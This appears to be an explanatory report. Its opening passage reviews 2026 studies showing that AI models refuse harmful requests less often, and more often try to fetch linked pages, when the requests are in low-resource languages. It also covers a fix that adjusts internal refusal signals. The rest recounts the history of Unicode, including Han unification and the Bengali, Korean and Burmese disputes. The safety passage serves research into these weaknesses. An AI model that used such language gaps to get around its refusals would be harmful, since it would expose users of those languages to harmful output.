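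*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) provides direct evidence that safety data is scarce. It examined about 20 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French and found that claims of broad coverage often failed for individual languages. Tests reviewed by native speakers were disproportionately missing for the smaller languages. The audit does not show how much of the drop in refusals this shortage causes.

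Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) come closest to a test in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models harmful requests that included a web address and recorded how often each tried to fetch the page instead of declining. The rate was 46.9% in English and averaged 67.4% in six other languages. The table gives the average over the ten models for each language.

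| Language | Text online | Bytes per letter | Models tried to fetch the page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | most | 1 | 47% |
| Chinese | more | 3 | 54% |
| Hindi | more | 3 | 58% |
| Swahili | less | 1 | 66% |
| Igbo | less | mostly 1 | 74% |
| Lao | less | 3 | 75% |
| Haitian Creole | less | mostly 1 | 77% |

The rate follows the amount of text online much more closely than the number of bytes. Haitian Creole uses the Latin alphabet but has a higher rate than Hindi and Chinese. However, byte counts only roughly predict token counts, and a tokenizer may still split rare Haitian words into several pieces.

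*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested the effect of the number of pieces more directly, though on matching names across scripts rather than on safety. Automatic conversion to Latin letters produced fewer pieces but lowered performance in most comparisons, while the Latin spellings people use improved it. Familiar spelling apparently mattered more than the number of pieces.

Aziz and colleagues improved refusals without changing the tokenizer. They took the difference between a model's average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten large languages, and used it to score prompts in the small ones. Harmful prompts in the small languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in the large languages, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) likewise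 finds only a weak connection to safety patterns learned in English, but makes no causal claim.

Using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, Aziz and colleagues reset the threshold and strengthened the signal in prompts that passed it. Refusals rose to 67.2% for harmful requests in the six languages and to 12.7% for harmless ones. Splitting text into small pieces therefore doesn't erase the information that a request is harmful, though it may be one reason the signal is weaker.

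No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have completely separated the effect of how a language is split from the effect of scarce safety data. That would require two comparisons. The first would use models trained on the same text and safety examples, but with vocabularies that split one language differently. The second would change only the number of safety examples in that language. For now, the evidence somewhat favours scarce safety data as the larger cause. It is also easier to address, since a developer can add safety examples in a language without replacing the vocabulary.

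## How Unicode merged Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters

In the 1980s the same bytes could stand for different characters on different computers. Miyazawa (宮澤, 2011), in *インターネット時代の文字コード* ("Character Codes in the Internet Age"), gives the example of bytes 230 and 185, which stand for 貉 (badger) in one common Japanese encoding, 羚 (antelope) in another, and the two characters æ¹ in a Western European encoding. Japan published a national code for Chinese characters (kanji in Japanese) in 1978, China in 1980, and South Korea a few years later. Each country numbered its characters independently.

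### One number for every character

In 1987, Joe Becker and Lee Collins of Xerox and Mark Davis of Apple began discussing a single code for all the world's text. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Early Years of Unicode*, Becker coined the name that December from "unique, universal, and uniform". Uniform meant that every character would take the same number of bits. Davis had worked on the first Japanese Macintosh system, where text mixed one-byte and two-byte characters. Some byte values could be either a whole character or half of one, which made the text easy to corrupt.

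Becker published a draft in August 1988. In its abstract, which appears in History of Information's *Joseph Becker, Lee Collins and Mark Davis Introduce the Unicode Universal Character Set*, he described Unicode as "wide-body ASCII", after the American code for English letters, and called 16 bits per character "more than sufficient" for all living languages. Sixteen bits give 65,536 (2¹⁶) code points.

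The designers stayed within that limit partly by leaving scripts out. Bortzmeyer (2019), in *Unicode à ses débuts*, points out that the draft omitted historical scripts and ranked living ones in a table by the gross national product of the countries using them. Davis (2011) later defended the 16-bit estimate, writing that it was enough under the designers' original plan, in which software would build rare Chinese characters from a general mechanism.

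The other saving came from giving Chinese, Japanese and Korean versions of a character the same number, which became known as Han unification. The merged list of 1992 had 20,902 characters, or 32% of the available code points. Three separate lists of that length would have taken 62,706 and left fewer than 3,000 for every other script, though the national lists of the time were shorter. Davis said of merging, "Without it, Unicode wouldn't work very well." The size limit, chosen by engineers at American companies, had become a reason to merge characters that people in East Asia write differently.

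The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting an alternative universal code, ISO 10646. Sekiguchi (関口, 2006), in *文字コード標準* ("Character Code Standards"), a teaching text by a Fujitsu engineer, explains that ISO planned four bytes per character, with room for about two billion characters. China, Japan and Korea would each have had a separate area for their existing national codes. Both Unicode and the ISO draft numbered the Latin alphabet once for all the languages that use it, but only Unicode did the same for Chinese characters.

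### What counts as the same character

Unicode assigns each character a number, called a code point, and leaves its drawn shape, called a glyph, to fonts. The small letter "g" looks like a 9 in some fonts and more like an 8 in others, but its code point is always 103. A single glyph can also stand for either of two characters. Miyazawa recalls that typists routinely used a capital O for a zero.

Chinese characters have many more variant forms than letters do, and people often disagree about which forms are the same character. The Unicode Consortium's rules sort the differences into three kinds. Forms can differ in meaning, as 澤 (marsh) and 機 (machine) do. They can differ in abstract shape, which is the components of a character and how they fit together. Or they can differ only in typeface, which is how a font draws the same abstract shape.

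For the original merged list, two forms shared a code point only if they passed three tests:

1. No primary source standard listed them as separate characters (the source separation rule).
2. They were historically related.
3. They had the same abstract shape.

For the third test, experts broke each character into its components. They compared the number of components, their positions and their internal structure, as well as the radical, the component that dictionaries use for sorting. They did not merge two forms if any of these differed, but they ignored small differences in how strokes touch, bend or end.

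The character 草 (grass) passed all three tests. In traditional Chinese fonts, its top has four strokes that form two separate crosses. Fonts for mainland China and Japan use three strokes, with one bar crossing both uprights. No source standard had listed the two forms separately, and they share an origin and a meaning. Their components also match, apart from the break in the bar, which the experts treated as a typeface difference. Both forms therefore share code point 33,609, and which one appears depends on the reader's font.

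Unicode kept the characters for "sword" separate. Japan's national code listed six historically related forms: 剣, 劍, 剱, 劔, 劒 and 釼. Unicode would probably have merged 劔 and 劒 because of their similar shapes, but the Japanese code had given all six forms separate numbers. Each therefore has its own code point in Unicode, from 21,091 for 剣 to 37,372 for 釼. Chinese standards added two more forms, 剑 and 劎.

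The source separation rule let organisations convert old files to Unicode and back without losing anything, but it also brought every inconsistency in the older codes into Unicode.

| Forms | Difference | Code points | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 內, 内 | 入 or 人 inside | 20,839 and 20,869 | China's standards listed both |
| 全 | 入 or 人 on top | 20,840 | no source standard listed both |
| 高, 髙 | a box or a "ladder" in the middle | 39,640 and 39,641 | a Taiwanese code listed both |
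| 葛 | 人 with a hook, or ヒ, at the bottom | 33,883 | no source standard listed both |

The pairs in the first two rows differ in the same way, but only the 內 pair got two numbers. China had changed the form of 內 during its script reforms and needed both versions in its documents. Korea had always used one form of 全, so it had no reason to number another.

The same rule kept simplified and traditional Chinese characters apart wherever China's standards distinguished them, as with 说 and 説. South Korea's code contained 268 duplicates because it gave some characters a separate number for each pronunciation. The Consortium compares this to giving the letter "a" separate numbers for its sounds in "hat", "able" and "father". It put the duplicates in a compatibility area so that Korean files could be converted without losing information. The experts dropped the source separation rule in 1992 and have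 not applied it to characters added since.

### From a font database to an international list

Han unification grew out of a database of identical Japanese and Chinese characters, which engineers at Xerox began in 1986 so that they could build a large Chinese font quickly. In July 1988 Apple bought a similar database from the Research Libraries Group, an American library organisation, and in August 1989 Becker and Collins combined the Xerox and Apple data. The Unicode Consortium's *Han Unification History* traces their unification criteria to the rules behind Japan's national code and to principles that Chinese experts were developing.

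The Unicode group proposed its list for ISO 10646 in September 1989. Interest in the proposal led to a meeting in Beijing that October, where the group and the Chinese experts began exchanging plans. At a second meeting in Seoul in February 1990 (March, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Chronology of Unicode Version 1.0*), the Korean delegation proposed a permanent group of East Asian countries and other interested organisations. The proposed group became the Chinese/Japanese/Korean Joint Research Group.

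Meanwhile, China was finishing its own merged list, GB 13000. The two sides compared their databases by computer, and each added the characters it lacked. They agreed to order the characters by the eighteenth-century Kangxi dictionary, and to use three modern dictionaries, from Japan, China and South Korea, for characters missing from Kangxi.

ISO's draft with separate national areas lost a vote in June 1991, and the ISO and Unicode projects began to merge. Sekiguchi describes the result as a set of compromises. Critics compared the combination to grafting bamboo onto a tree. ISO kept its four-byte space, but everyone would use only the two-byte part until it filled up. Chinese, Japanese and Korean would share code points for Chinese characters, as Unicode wanted.

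The joint group first met in Tokyo in July 1991. It started from the merged GB 13000 and checked it against rules that Miyazawa and other Japanese delegates had written. It finished the list on 27 March 1992. The Consortium published it that June, and ISO published it in 1993.

The Consortium describes what happened in those months as a check of existing work, whereas Sekiguchi writes that the participants judged Unicode's earlier approach unsuitable and redid the merging. Both accounts contradict the belief, which Sekiguchi still occasionally encountered in 2006, that Americans who knew nothing about kanji had thrown the list together.

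In October 1993 the group became a formal part of ISO, and it is now called the Ideographic Research Group. China, Japan, both Koreas, Hong Kong, Macao, Vietnam and the United Kingdom submit characters to it, as do the Unicode Consortium, the Taipei Computer Association and a project on Buddhist texts.

### The case against merging

A country could send delegates without agreeing to unification. According to a mailing-list post from October 1993, someone at an ISO meeting in Rennes presented unification as a consensus of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean national bodies. Ohta (1993), writing from the Tokyo Institute of Technology, replied that it was "absolutely not" a consensus. That year the Japan Electronic Industries Development Association, a trade body, published a pamphlet of criticisms whose title translates as "We are worried about the future character encoding system".

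Sekiguchi recalls that the Japanese debate had become muddled by the mid-1990s. Some people objected to particular mergers. Others didn't want foreigners to control Japanese kanji, feared absorption into a Chinese cultural sphere, or thought computers would restrict human creativity. Sekiguchi admits he was too involved in the dispute to summarise it objectively.

The most precise objection was that the same character can look different in different languages. Part of 骨 (bone) is mirrored between Chinese and Japanese fonts, and the two forms of 直 (straight) also differ visibly. Plain text stores only code points, so it doesn't record which form the author meant. It therefore can't show both forms in a textbook that compares them, or preserve an old spelling for a historian.

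According to a correspondent of Ohta, the Japanese position was that any character standard should cover correct display, while the Western position was that display lay outside the standard. Ohta argued that a code that needs extra information about language can't be called universal. If software has to carry that information anyway, it could just as well record which of the old national codes a text uses.

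The Consortium usually replies by comparing the shared characters to the Latin alphabet. "Chat" is spelled the same whether it is the French word for cat or the English word for a conversation, and nobody wants a separate alphabet for each language. This answers the worry that a shared character might have different meanings. It answers the complaint about appearance less well, because the English "chat" doesn't look misspelled to a French reader.

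Ohta made his own comparison with alphabets, asking whether he might merge "a" with the Greek alpha. Unicode keeps the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A separate although they look identical. This separation helps Japan as well as Europe. Japan's 1978 code already contained Greek and Cyrillic letters alongside its kanji, so merging them would have broken the conversion of Japanese files.

#### Names

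Some of the strongest feelings were about personal names. People who spell the surname Takahashi 髙橋 can record it exactly because the Taiwanese code listed 髙, but people whose names contain an unusual form of 葛 cannot. Miyazawa's 2006 poster for Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) mentions people who say that a name isn't theirs unless it appears in the old form.

#### TRON code

TRON, a Japanese project to design a whole family of computer systems, produced a rival code without Han unification. TRON code gives characters from different national lists separate places and uses special codes to switch between them. Plain text can therefore contain a Japanese 骨 and a Chinese 骨, each in its own form. But a search for one will miss the other unless the software is programmed to match them.

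In March 1989 a Japanese centre for educational computing chose a TRON-based system for schools. In April the Office of the US Trade Representative listed it as a trade barrier. American officials dropped the threat of sanctions after protests, but the Japanese trade ministry later agreed to a request to cancel the school system. Microsoft's MS-DOS became standard in Japan, followed by Windows, which adopted Unicode. TRON's systems lost for political and commercial reasons before Unicode was published, so the fate of TRON code is poor evidence about whether separate lists could have worked.

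### Miyazawa's defence

Miyazawa helped write the rules, so he is not neutral, but several of his points don't depend on his authority. The quarrel is older than Unicode. He dates the uproar over kanji codes to 1983, when a revision of Japan's own code swapped the old and new forms of some characters just as personal computers were spreading. Japan's code also merged variant forms, and its committee didn't spell out the criteria until 1997, because the people who made the first version had thought them common sense.

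Scholars do not offer a better dividing line either. The Kangxi dictionary treats 埜 as an ancient form of 野 (field). A leading Japanese dictionary lists the two characters separately, and another puts them under one entry. Old books are also inconsistent. Miyazawa found an advertisement from the Edo period, which ended in 1868, for a book by Katsushika Taito, another name for the artist Hokusai. The advertisement wrote Katsushika with one form of 葛, and the book itself used the other.

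The NII poster also reviews other designs. One would let anybody register a character, but then trivial variants would get separate numbers. Another would build characters from parts, such as 例 from 人 and 列, but many characters can be divided in more than one way. A third would give each character a number and each of its forms a second number, so 戶, 户 and 戸 would be forms 1, 2 and 3 of the character for "door". Miyazawa knew of no case where this had worked outside a single organisation, perhaps because there were too many forms to control.

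He concedes that his rules have limits. National codes predate them, so exceptions like 髙 were unavoidable. Shape alone can't always identify a character, and no set of rules will satisfy everyone. He regards arguments over tiny differences as a waste of intellectual effort and blames them on people knowing kanji less well than they used to.

Official practice in Japan has moved partly toward his position. Zhu (朱), in *｢絶対漢字｣と漢字の｢字体｣* ("'Absolute Kanji' and the Shapes of Kanji"), describes a measure that local governments introduced in January 2016 along with personal identity numbers. It reduces the set of characters for recording names from about 60,000 in the official registers to about 10,000. This suits administrators but doesn't satisfy people who want the exact form of a character in their name.

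### What later versions repaired

Unicode later expanded beyond 16 bits to 1,114,112 code points. Goundry (2001), in *Why Unicode Won't Work on the Internet*, objected that 16 bits could hold only about 65,000 of the world's more than 170,000 characters. He was right about 16 bits, but Unicode had already expanded by then. The expansion gave up the uniform width that Unicode's founders had wanted, and characters vary in length in both UTF-8 and UTF-16. The number of unified Chinese characters has grown from 20,902 to 101,997, mostly through the addition of rare and historical ones.

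The extra space removed the original practical reason for merging, but the characters stayed merged. Sekiguchi reports that by 2006 people had mostly stopped arguing about whether to merge and were working on ways to select a particular form of a merged character.

Unicode's main way to specify a character's form is the variation sequence. The writer's software puts an invisible code point, called a variation selector, directly after the character. One selector after 葛 specifies the form with 人 and a hook, and another specifies the form with ヒ. Unicode has 256 selectors. A public database records the form each sequence stands for, and it now contains tens of thousands of sequences for Chinese characters.

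This resembles the two-level numbering in Miyazawa's poster, except that the second level is optional. A program that doesn't recognise the selector can ignore it and still show 葛 in its usual form. The exact form appears only if the font includes it and every program along the way keeps the selector. A registry office can ensure this in its own systems, but not in those of the banks and airlines that receive the name.

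In ordinary reading, fonts and language tags usually select the right regional form of a merged character. A phone sold in Japan normally shows Japanese forms by default. The author of a web page can tag one passage as Japanese and another as Chinese, and the browser chooses a suitable font for each. But file names and plain-text messages cannot carry such tags, and a device with a single font can show only one form. Chinese has standard tags for its simplified and traditional scripts, but Japanese has no equivalent pair for the forms used before and after Japan's character reforms.

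Some of those older Japanese forms have a separate code point in the compatibility area. The old form of 海 (sea), for example, is number 64,069, and the ordinary character is 28,023. Unicode defines the two as equivalent, so software that converts text to a standard form replaces the old form with the ordinary one. The Consortium has since defined variation sequences for these characters, which preserve the distinction when text is converted.

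The experts have also corrected mergers that should not have happened. The standard lists 19 characters added for this purpose since version 5.1, including three in version 17.0. Undoing a merger that followed the rules is much harder. Unicode's stability policy prevents the Consortium from renumbering existing characters, and if the Consortium gave the Japanese form of 骨 a new code point, decades of Japanese text would still contain the old one.

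## How Unicode handled Bengali, Korean and Burmese disputes

The Unicode Consortium can't change a character's number once it is assigned, so people need to raise objections before then. The decision to assign one lies mainly with the Unicode Technical Committee, a group of Consortium members that meets about four times a year. Software companies hold most of the committee's votes, and some language communities have accused it of making rules for scripts it doesn't understand.

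### How a character gets its number

Anyone can propose a character, but the proposal has to show that people use it in writing or once did. A working group of script specialists examines it first. If the committee agrees, it gives the character a provisional name and number, and later chooses the version of the standard in which it will appear. This can take years. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026), the committee assigned a number that July to a sign in Brahmi, an ancient Indian script, four years after the proposal arrived. The specialists had first wanted to be sure that the sign would cause no major trouble for fonts or line breaking.

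When a question is disputed, the committee publishes a paper setting out the options, called a Public Review Issue, and anyone can comment. Each meeting also has a page for general comments, such as the Unicode Consortium's *Other Feedback for UTC #189*, which had a closing date of 5 October 2026. The committee posts proposals and minutes online.

Countries vote in a separate committee at ISO, which keeps the character list of ISO 10646 in step with Unicode's. Ten countries sent delegates to its June 2026 meeting in Paris. Anderson (2026), in *IR report from ISO/IEC JTC1 SC2 and WG2 meeting June 22-26, 2026*, reports that India's standards bureau successfully asked for more time to review a script called Chisoi, and China for a different name for an ancient style of Chinese writing. The Technical Committee had already approved Chisoi for version 18.0, but in July it postponed the script and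 renamed 11,328 characters. Ken Whistler, one of the committee's longest-serving members, called such late removals highly disruptive. National bodies can therefore delay a character that the companies have accepted.

That arrangement may change. *Proposed draft Terms of Reference for ISO/IEC 10646/MA* (Constable, 2025) suggests handing decisions to an agency with seven votes: two for the Consortium, two for the Ideographic Research Group and three for people the ISO committee elects. The agency could add urgent characters faster, but it could keep its discussions private and would not have to publish its members' names. The committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 2 (2026), has extended its study of the idea to 2027.

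### Who votes in the Technical Committee

Voting rights in the Unicode Consortium depend on membership level. The Consortium's *Membership Levels* lists full membership at $50,000 a year, with one vote, and supporting membership at $20,000, with half a vote. Associate members pay $5,000 and individuals $75, and neither can vote. Non-profit organisations can ask for a discount.

The table compares a 2026 meeting with an earlier one recorded in the Unicode Consortium's *Pre-Preliminary Minutes of the UTC 110 / L2 207 Joint Meeting* (2007).

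| | February 2007 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes of regular attenders | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Votes needed for a quorum | 7 | 2.25 |
| Companies present at the start | Adobe, Apple, Basis, Google, IBM, JustSystems, Microsoft, Sun, Sybase | Adobe, Apple, Google, Microsoft |
| Other voting members present | University of California, Berkeley | University of California, Berkeley |

Governments can also pay for voting membership. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® Consortium Membership History* lists India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Oman and several Indian states. In 2026 India's technology ministry and the state of Tamil Nadu each had half a vote, but neither attended regularly. Nor did four of the eight full members, all of them companies.

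McGowan, a vice-president of the Consortium, explained in 2004 that an ordinary motion needs more than half of the qualified votes and that overturning an established policy needs two thirds. If the majority rule still holds and covers only regular attenders, two companies and Berkeley could pass a motion with 2.5 votes. The committee rarely counts votes, because it settles nearly everything by consensus. In one of the few votes recorded in 2007, seven members supported republishing a report on Unicode in web pages, Google opposed it, and Apple and JustSystems abstained.

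### The Bengali letter khanda ta

Bengali consonant letters have a built-in vowel, so ত reads "ta". A small mark below the letter, the virama, silences the vowel, as in ত্. Khanda ta, written ৎ, also stands for a "t" without a vowel. The dispute was over whether khanda ta was a separate letter or just another way to draw ত্.

In *Building a Multilingual Internet*, Hossain (2022) reconstructed the dispute from mailing lists, committee papers and interviews. Unicode had taken its design for Indian scripts from ISCII, India's national code, whose engineers had worked mostly from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In Devanagari, a consonant that loses its vowel often shrinks to a half-form and joins the next letter. Unicode treated khanda ta like a half-form and gave it no number. Software was supposed to draw khanda ta when ta, the virama and an invisible joining character appeared in a row.

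This went wrong because Bengali writes some vowel signs to the left of the consonant they follow in speech. Khanda ta never takes a vowel sign, but a program that treated it and the next consonant as one unit would put that consonant's vowel sign to the left of both, so readers saw a misspelled word.

#### Four years of complaints

A Bangladeshi user reported the missing letter on Unicode's mailing list in July 2000, and the Indian government asked for a separate character the following year. Volunteers did much of the technical work. Andy White, a hobbyist, documented the display errors on his blog in 2002. Members of Ankur, an online group that made free Bengali software, tested fonts and supported White's suggested fix. In August 2003 the Technical Committee decided how to treat two other Bengali letters but took no action on khanda ta.

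Gautam Sengupta, a linguist at the University of Hyderabad, took up the case that December at a conference in Tokyo. He compared khanda ta with anusvara, another Bengali sign for a consonant without a vowel, which already had its own code point. In February 2004 the committee asked Peter Constable, who worked on typography at Microsoft, to write a review paper. His thirteen-page paper compared four options.

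| Option | Main supporter | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the existing sequence and explain it better | Constable, at first | makes khanda ta an exception to the usual rules |
| Use a sequence of four code points | Paul Nelson of Microsoft, earlier | still produced display errors, according to White |
| Use a different sequence of ta, virama and a control character | White, and Sengupta at first | users might have to type the control character themselves |
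| Add a new character | Sengupta and the Indian government | a search for ৎ would miss ত্, and ISO also had to agree |

#### A letter or a form

Opponents of a new character had a reasonable case. Stefan Baums, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that khanda ta was a fossilised way of writing ta with a virama, and that several Malayalam letters had similar origins. If the committee gave khanda ta a number, it could expect requests for those letters too. Constable added that no Bengali text required a new character, since sequences of existing characters could represent every word. Some Bengali speakers also thought of khanda ta as a variant of ta.

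Ketaki Kushari Dyson, a writer and translator, replied that the two forms represented the same sound but weren't interchangeable. A foreign name such as Tsvetayeva needs ত্, and writing it with khanda ta would be a spelling mistake, like writing "kab" for "cab". Sengupta then gave pairs of words that sound alike but have different meanings, one spelled with ত্ and the other with ৎ. A reader searching for মৎ wouldn't also want every মত্. Constable said a search program could tell the sequences apart, but conceded this might not be the best design.

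Constable also wanted evidence that Bengali dictionaries sorted khanda ta separately, but the one he consulted seemed to mix it with ta. Two days before the committee met, Sayamindu Dasgupta of Ankur sent a note from a 1994 dictionary by the Bangla Academy, Bangladesh's language authority. The dictionary's editors treated khanda ta as an independent letter and placed it after ta and all of ta's combinations.

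By then the discussion had turned bitter. Omi Azad, a Bangladeshi volunteer, told Constable to respect users' wishes because "we are the people who are going to use it". Sengupta accused Constable of serving corporate interests and suggested a boycott. He apologised after reading Constable's final report, which presented the evidence for a new character and concluded that every alternative had shortcomings.

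The committee was still not fully convinced when it met in Toronto in mid-June 2004. Constable recalls telling the others that leaving khanda ta out would cause no significant problems for the design but that the issue would not go away, and asking, "How much more time do we want to spend continuing to deliberate?" They agreed to add it. In the announcement, McGowan stressed that Unicode doesn't promise a code point for every distinct unit of writing, and that the committee was not endorsing anyone's opinion. Khanda ta was assigned code point 2,510 in Unicode 4.1, released in March 2005.

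Baums may well have been right about the letter's history, but that didn't settle how modern readers use it, just as J is now a separate letter although it began as a form of I. The evidence from spelling and sorting was strong, and the display errors gave the committee a practical reason to act on it. Because most of this evidence existed in 2000, much of the delay came from the time it took someone to collect it in a form the committee would accept. The Indian government had asked for the character in letters that gave little technical justification. Bangladesh joined the Consortium only afterwards.

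One complaint from a Bangladeshi user is harder to answer. He asked why Unicode had single code points for accented Latin letters when it could also build them from a letter and an accent. Unicode kept them because older codes already contained them, as it did with the Japanese variants of "sword". That policy favoured countries that had published a code early, and Bangladesh had none at the time.

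### The Korean syllables that moved

Korean writers combine the letters of the Korean alphabet, Hangul, into square syllables. A modern syllable has one of 19 first consonants and one of 21 vowels, and it can end in one of 27 final consonants or in none. That makes

19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172

possible syllables. Unicode 1.1 had only 6,656 of them, in three separate blocks. Unicode 2.0 replaced these in July 1996 with one block that contains all 11,172 in alphabetical order. Software can now calculate a syllable's number instead of looking it up:

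code point = 44,032 + (L × 21 + V) × 28 + T

where L, V and T are the positions of the first consonant, vowel and final consonant, counted from 0 (for T, 0 means no final consonant). The syllable 한 ("han") has L = 18, V = 0 and T = 4, so its number is 44,032 + 378 × 28 + 4 = 54,620.

The new arrangement was better, but it gave every Korean syllable a new number. 가 ("ga") moved from 13,312 to 44,032. The Consortium later reused the old space, mostly for rare Chinese characters, as Wikipedia's *Hangul (obsolete Unicode block)* notes. A Korean file from before the change would therefore open today as a string of unrelated Chinese characters, and nothing in the file would show that it used the old numbers.

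It is uncertain how many such files existed. doc.surf's *hangul syllables* gives the official justification, that nobody had any software or data using the old numbers, and calls it probably true but impossible to prove. Most Korean computers still used national codes, so the move may have damaged very little. It also meant that the Unicode and ISO standards differed for a while. Whistler (2002) recalled that the ISO ballot closed only in December 1996, five months after Unicode 2.0 came out, and that font problems then delayed publication.

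People involved called the episode the "Korean mess" and resolved never to repeat it. The resulting rule, which applies from version 2.0 onwards, appears in the Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard*: "Once a character is encoded, it will not be moved or removed." The Consortium can discourage people from using a character, but the character keeps its number. The Consortium's 2000 draft, *Unicode policies on the stability of character encodings*, also rules out changing a character's name.

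Unicode keeps its character numbers the same in every later version, so programs can rely on them. But this permanence hurts communities whose scripts were handled poorly at first. Anderson and Morey, in *Negotiating The Issues Of Encoding And Producing Traditional Scripts On Computers*, give the example of Assamese, which shares a script with Bengali. An Assamese letter that Bengali doesn't use is officially named "Bengali letter ra with middle diagonal". Indian newspapers covered the controversy in 2012. The Consortium couldn't change the name, so it mentioned Assamese in the accompanying text. When Bangladesh asked it to replace "Bengali" with "Bangla", the Consortium changed the documentation to "Bengali (Bangla)" but kept the character names.

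Design mistakes are more serious than naming mistakes. Constable told Hossain that Unicode might handle the Indian scripts significantly differently if it could start over. Now it can only add to its existing encoding of them. Font makers had to support the new character for khanda ta, and searches may have to look for both that character and the old sequence, which text written before 2005 can still contain.

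But the rule doesn't guarantee that old text stays correct. In New Tai Lue, a script from southern China, some vowels are written to the left of the consonant they follow in speech. Unicode originally stored them in spoken order, but users wanted to type them in the order they appear on the page. The committee switched to the visible order in Unicode 8.0. Every character kept its code point, but the correct order of characters in some words changed, so existing files needed conversion.

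### Burmese and the Zawgyi font

Unicode added the Burmese script in the late 1990s, but most people in Myanmar could not use the standard until years later. Burmese letters stack, and the marks around them change width to fit, so a computer needs special software to arrange them. Windows could not display the script properly without extra software until Windows 8 in 2012.

Zawgyi, a font that spread in the second half of the 2000s, avoided the problem. Its makers gave many shapes their own code points, so the wide and narrow versions of the same mark had different numbers. Ordinary software could then show readable Burmese by placing one shape after another. The extra shapes took up code points in the Burmese block, including some that Unicode needed for the country's minority languages, such as Shan and Mon. Bloggers adopted the font, and when mobile phones became cheap in the 2010s, shops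 and manufacturers installed it on most of them.

In 2008, Unicode 5.1 added separate characters for Burmese marks that had previously required sequences of characters. It gave some of them code points that Zawgyi was already using for something else.

| Code point | Meaning in Unicode 5.1 | Meaning in Zawgyi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,153 | stacks the next consonant underneath | silences the vowel |
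| 4,154 | silences the vowel | adds "y" after a consonant |
| 4,155 | adds "y" after a consonant | adds "r" after a consonant |
| 4,156 | adds "r" after a consonant | adds "w" after a consonant |
| 4,157 | adds "w" after a consonant | adds "h" to a consonant |

Zawgyi also stores the vowel sign ေ before its consonant, matching its position on screen, while Unicode stores it after. A message written in one system looked garbled on a phone set up for the other, so some people posted everything in both. Zawgyi allowed several character sequences that looked identical on screen, which made search unreliable.

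Myanmar's government set 1 October 2019 as the date for a national switch to Unicode. Phone makers had to supply new fonts and keyboards, and publishers and offices had to convert their websites and records. People couldn't all change on the same day, so Facebook and other services converted messages automatically to suit each reader's phone.

To convert Zawgyi text to Unicode, a program has to reorder letters and replace several Zawgyi shapes with one Unicode character, so a table of numbers is not enough. The program first has to guess which system the text uses, because both use the same range of code points and plain text has no label to distinguish them. A word that begins with ေ is almost certainly Zawgyi, since correct Unicode text never puts that sign first. But a short name may be valid in both systems and mean different things. Programs therefore estimate which system is more likely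 from the sequence of characters, and they can be wrong.

Unicode's promise never to move a character did not protect Zawgyi users, because Zawgyi was unofficial. The promise was also of limited help to people who had followed the official standard, because the 2008 changes altered the correct spelling of existing words.

#### Smaller languages in the same block

The official standard also caused problems for smaller communities. Anderson and Morey describe the Tai Phake of north-eastern India, who number about 2,000 and write some letters very differently from the Burmese. Nobody consulted them when Unicode added the script, and the standard fonts show the forms of Burmese, which has 32 million speakers. The two forms share a number, as Chinese and Japanese characters do, so a Facebook page can't show both. Experts telephoned the Technical Committee in August 2014 to ask for separate characters,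 but the members didn't reach a consensus and dropped the subject for the time being.

### Do companies decide for communities?

The dispute over Malayalam, a language of southern India, led to the most direct accusation against a company. Malayalam script has letters called chillus for consonants without a vowel, and the khanda ta decision encouraged people who wanted separate code points for them. The dispute lasted from late 2004 into 2007. At the February 2007 meeting, a subgroup discussed Malayalam for an hour every day, and the committee eventually added the letters.

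The dispute then moved to a combination pronounced "nta". Schestowitz (2009), in *Microsoft and Unicode*, relays an Indian blogger's complaint that the natural spelling was an ordinary "na", a virama and "rra". Unicode instead specified a chillu "n" as the first letter, although a chillu is meant to prevent letters from combining. The blogger wrote that Unicode chose this spelling to match Microsoft's Kartika font, which didn't recognise the natural one. An Indian reader who sent Schestowitz the post added that a Microsoft representative had argued for the change to hide the font's bug.

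The linguistic objection deserves an answer, but the post gives only one side and doesn't establish why the committee agreed. A company can have a legitimate reason to defend its font's existing behavior, since millions of documents may depend on it, but a dominant company can create that reason itself by shipping a faulty font.

Microsoft also had a double role in the khanda ta case. Constable judged the options and presented them to the committee, while his employer made the software that would have to display the letter. His analysis helped the Bengali side in the end, but Sengupta had no vote and had to persuade him first. Hossain also writes that Microsoft's display software for Indian scripts relied so heavily on Devanagari that Constable had to redesign it when he reached Oriya (now usually called Odia). The new version came out with Windows Vista in 2007. A character's number in the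 standard is of little use until companies make software that can display the character, so they have influence regardless of how the committee votes.

Openness limits that influence only if people can follow the discussion. The Indian reader who wrote to Schestowitz in 2009 also complained that minutes appeared late. In July 2026 a committee officer apologised for delaying the approved minutes of five meetings. But the published papers are unusually detailed, and Hossain used them to trace who had argued what about a single letter almost twenty years earlier.

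The companies have also approved many characters that were unlikely to earn them money. At the 2007 meeting they accepted 61 characters for Avestan, the script of ancient Zoroastrian texts, 88 for Bamum, from Cameroon, and 76 for Meitei Mayek, from north-eastern India. The Script Encoding Initiative supported the Avestan and Meitei Mayek proposals. Deborah Anderson started the initiative at Berkeley in 2002 to fund research on minority and historical scripts. Hossain, who is now the ISO committee's liaison to the initiative, wrote her study before taking that role. Stanford's SILICON project, which supports languages with little presence online, joined the Unicode Consortium with half a vote in 2024 (Unicode Consortium, 2024).

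The committee has become more welcoming since 2004. In 2010 it set up a group to review script proposals every month and help their authors improve them. It has also appointed liaisons to language communities, including Tamil speakers, some of whom had campaigned for a boycott of Unicode. Whistler, once among the strictest gatekeepers, told Hossain that the committee now analyses each writing system on its own terms. He thinks a design that needs many invisible joining characters is more trouble than it's worth.

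The charge that companies simply impose their wishes therefore goes too far, but the process still favours people who know its rules. Anderson and Morey write that preparing a proposal is hard for an academic linguist and almost impossible for most speakers of a small language. They have succeeded by sending a Unicode expert to the community or bringing a language expert to the committee, but both approaches require travel funding.

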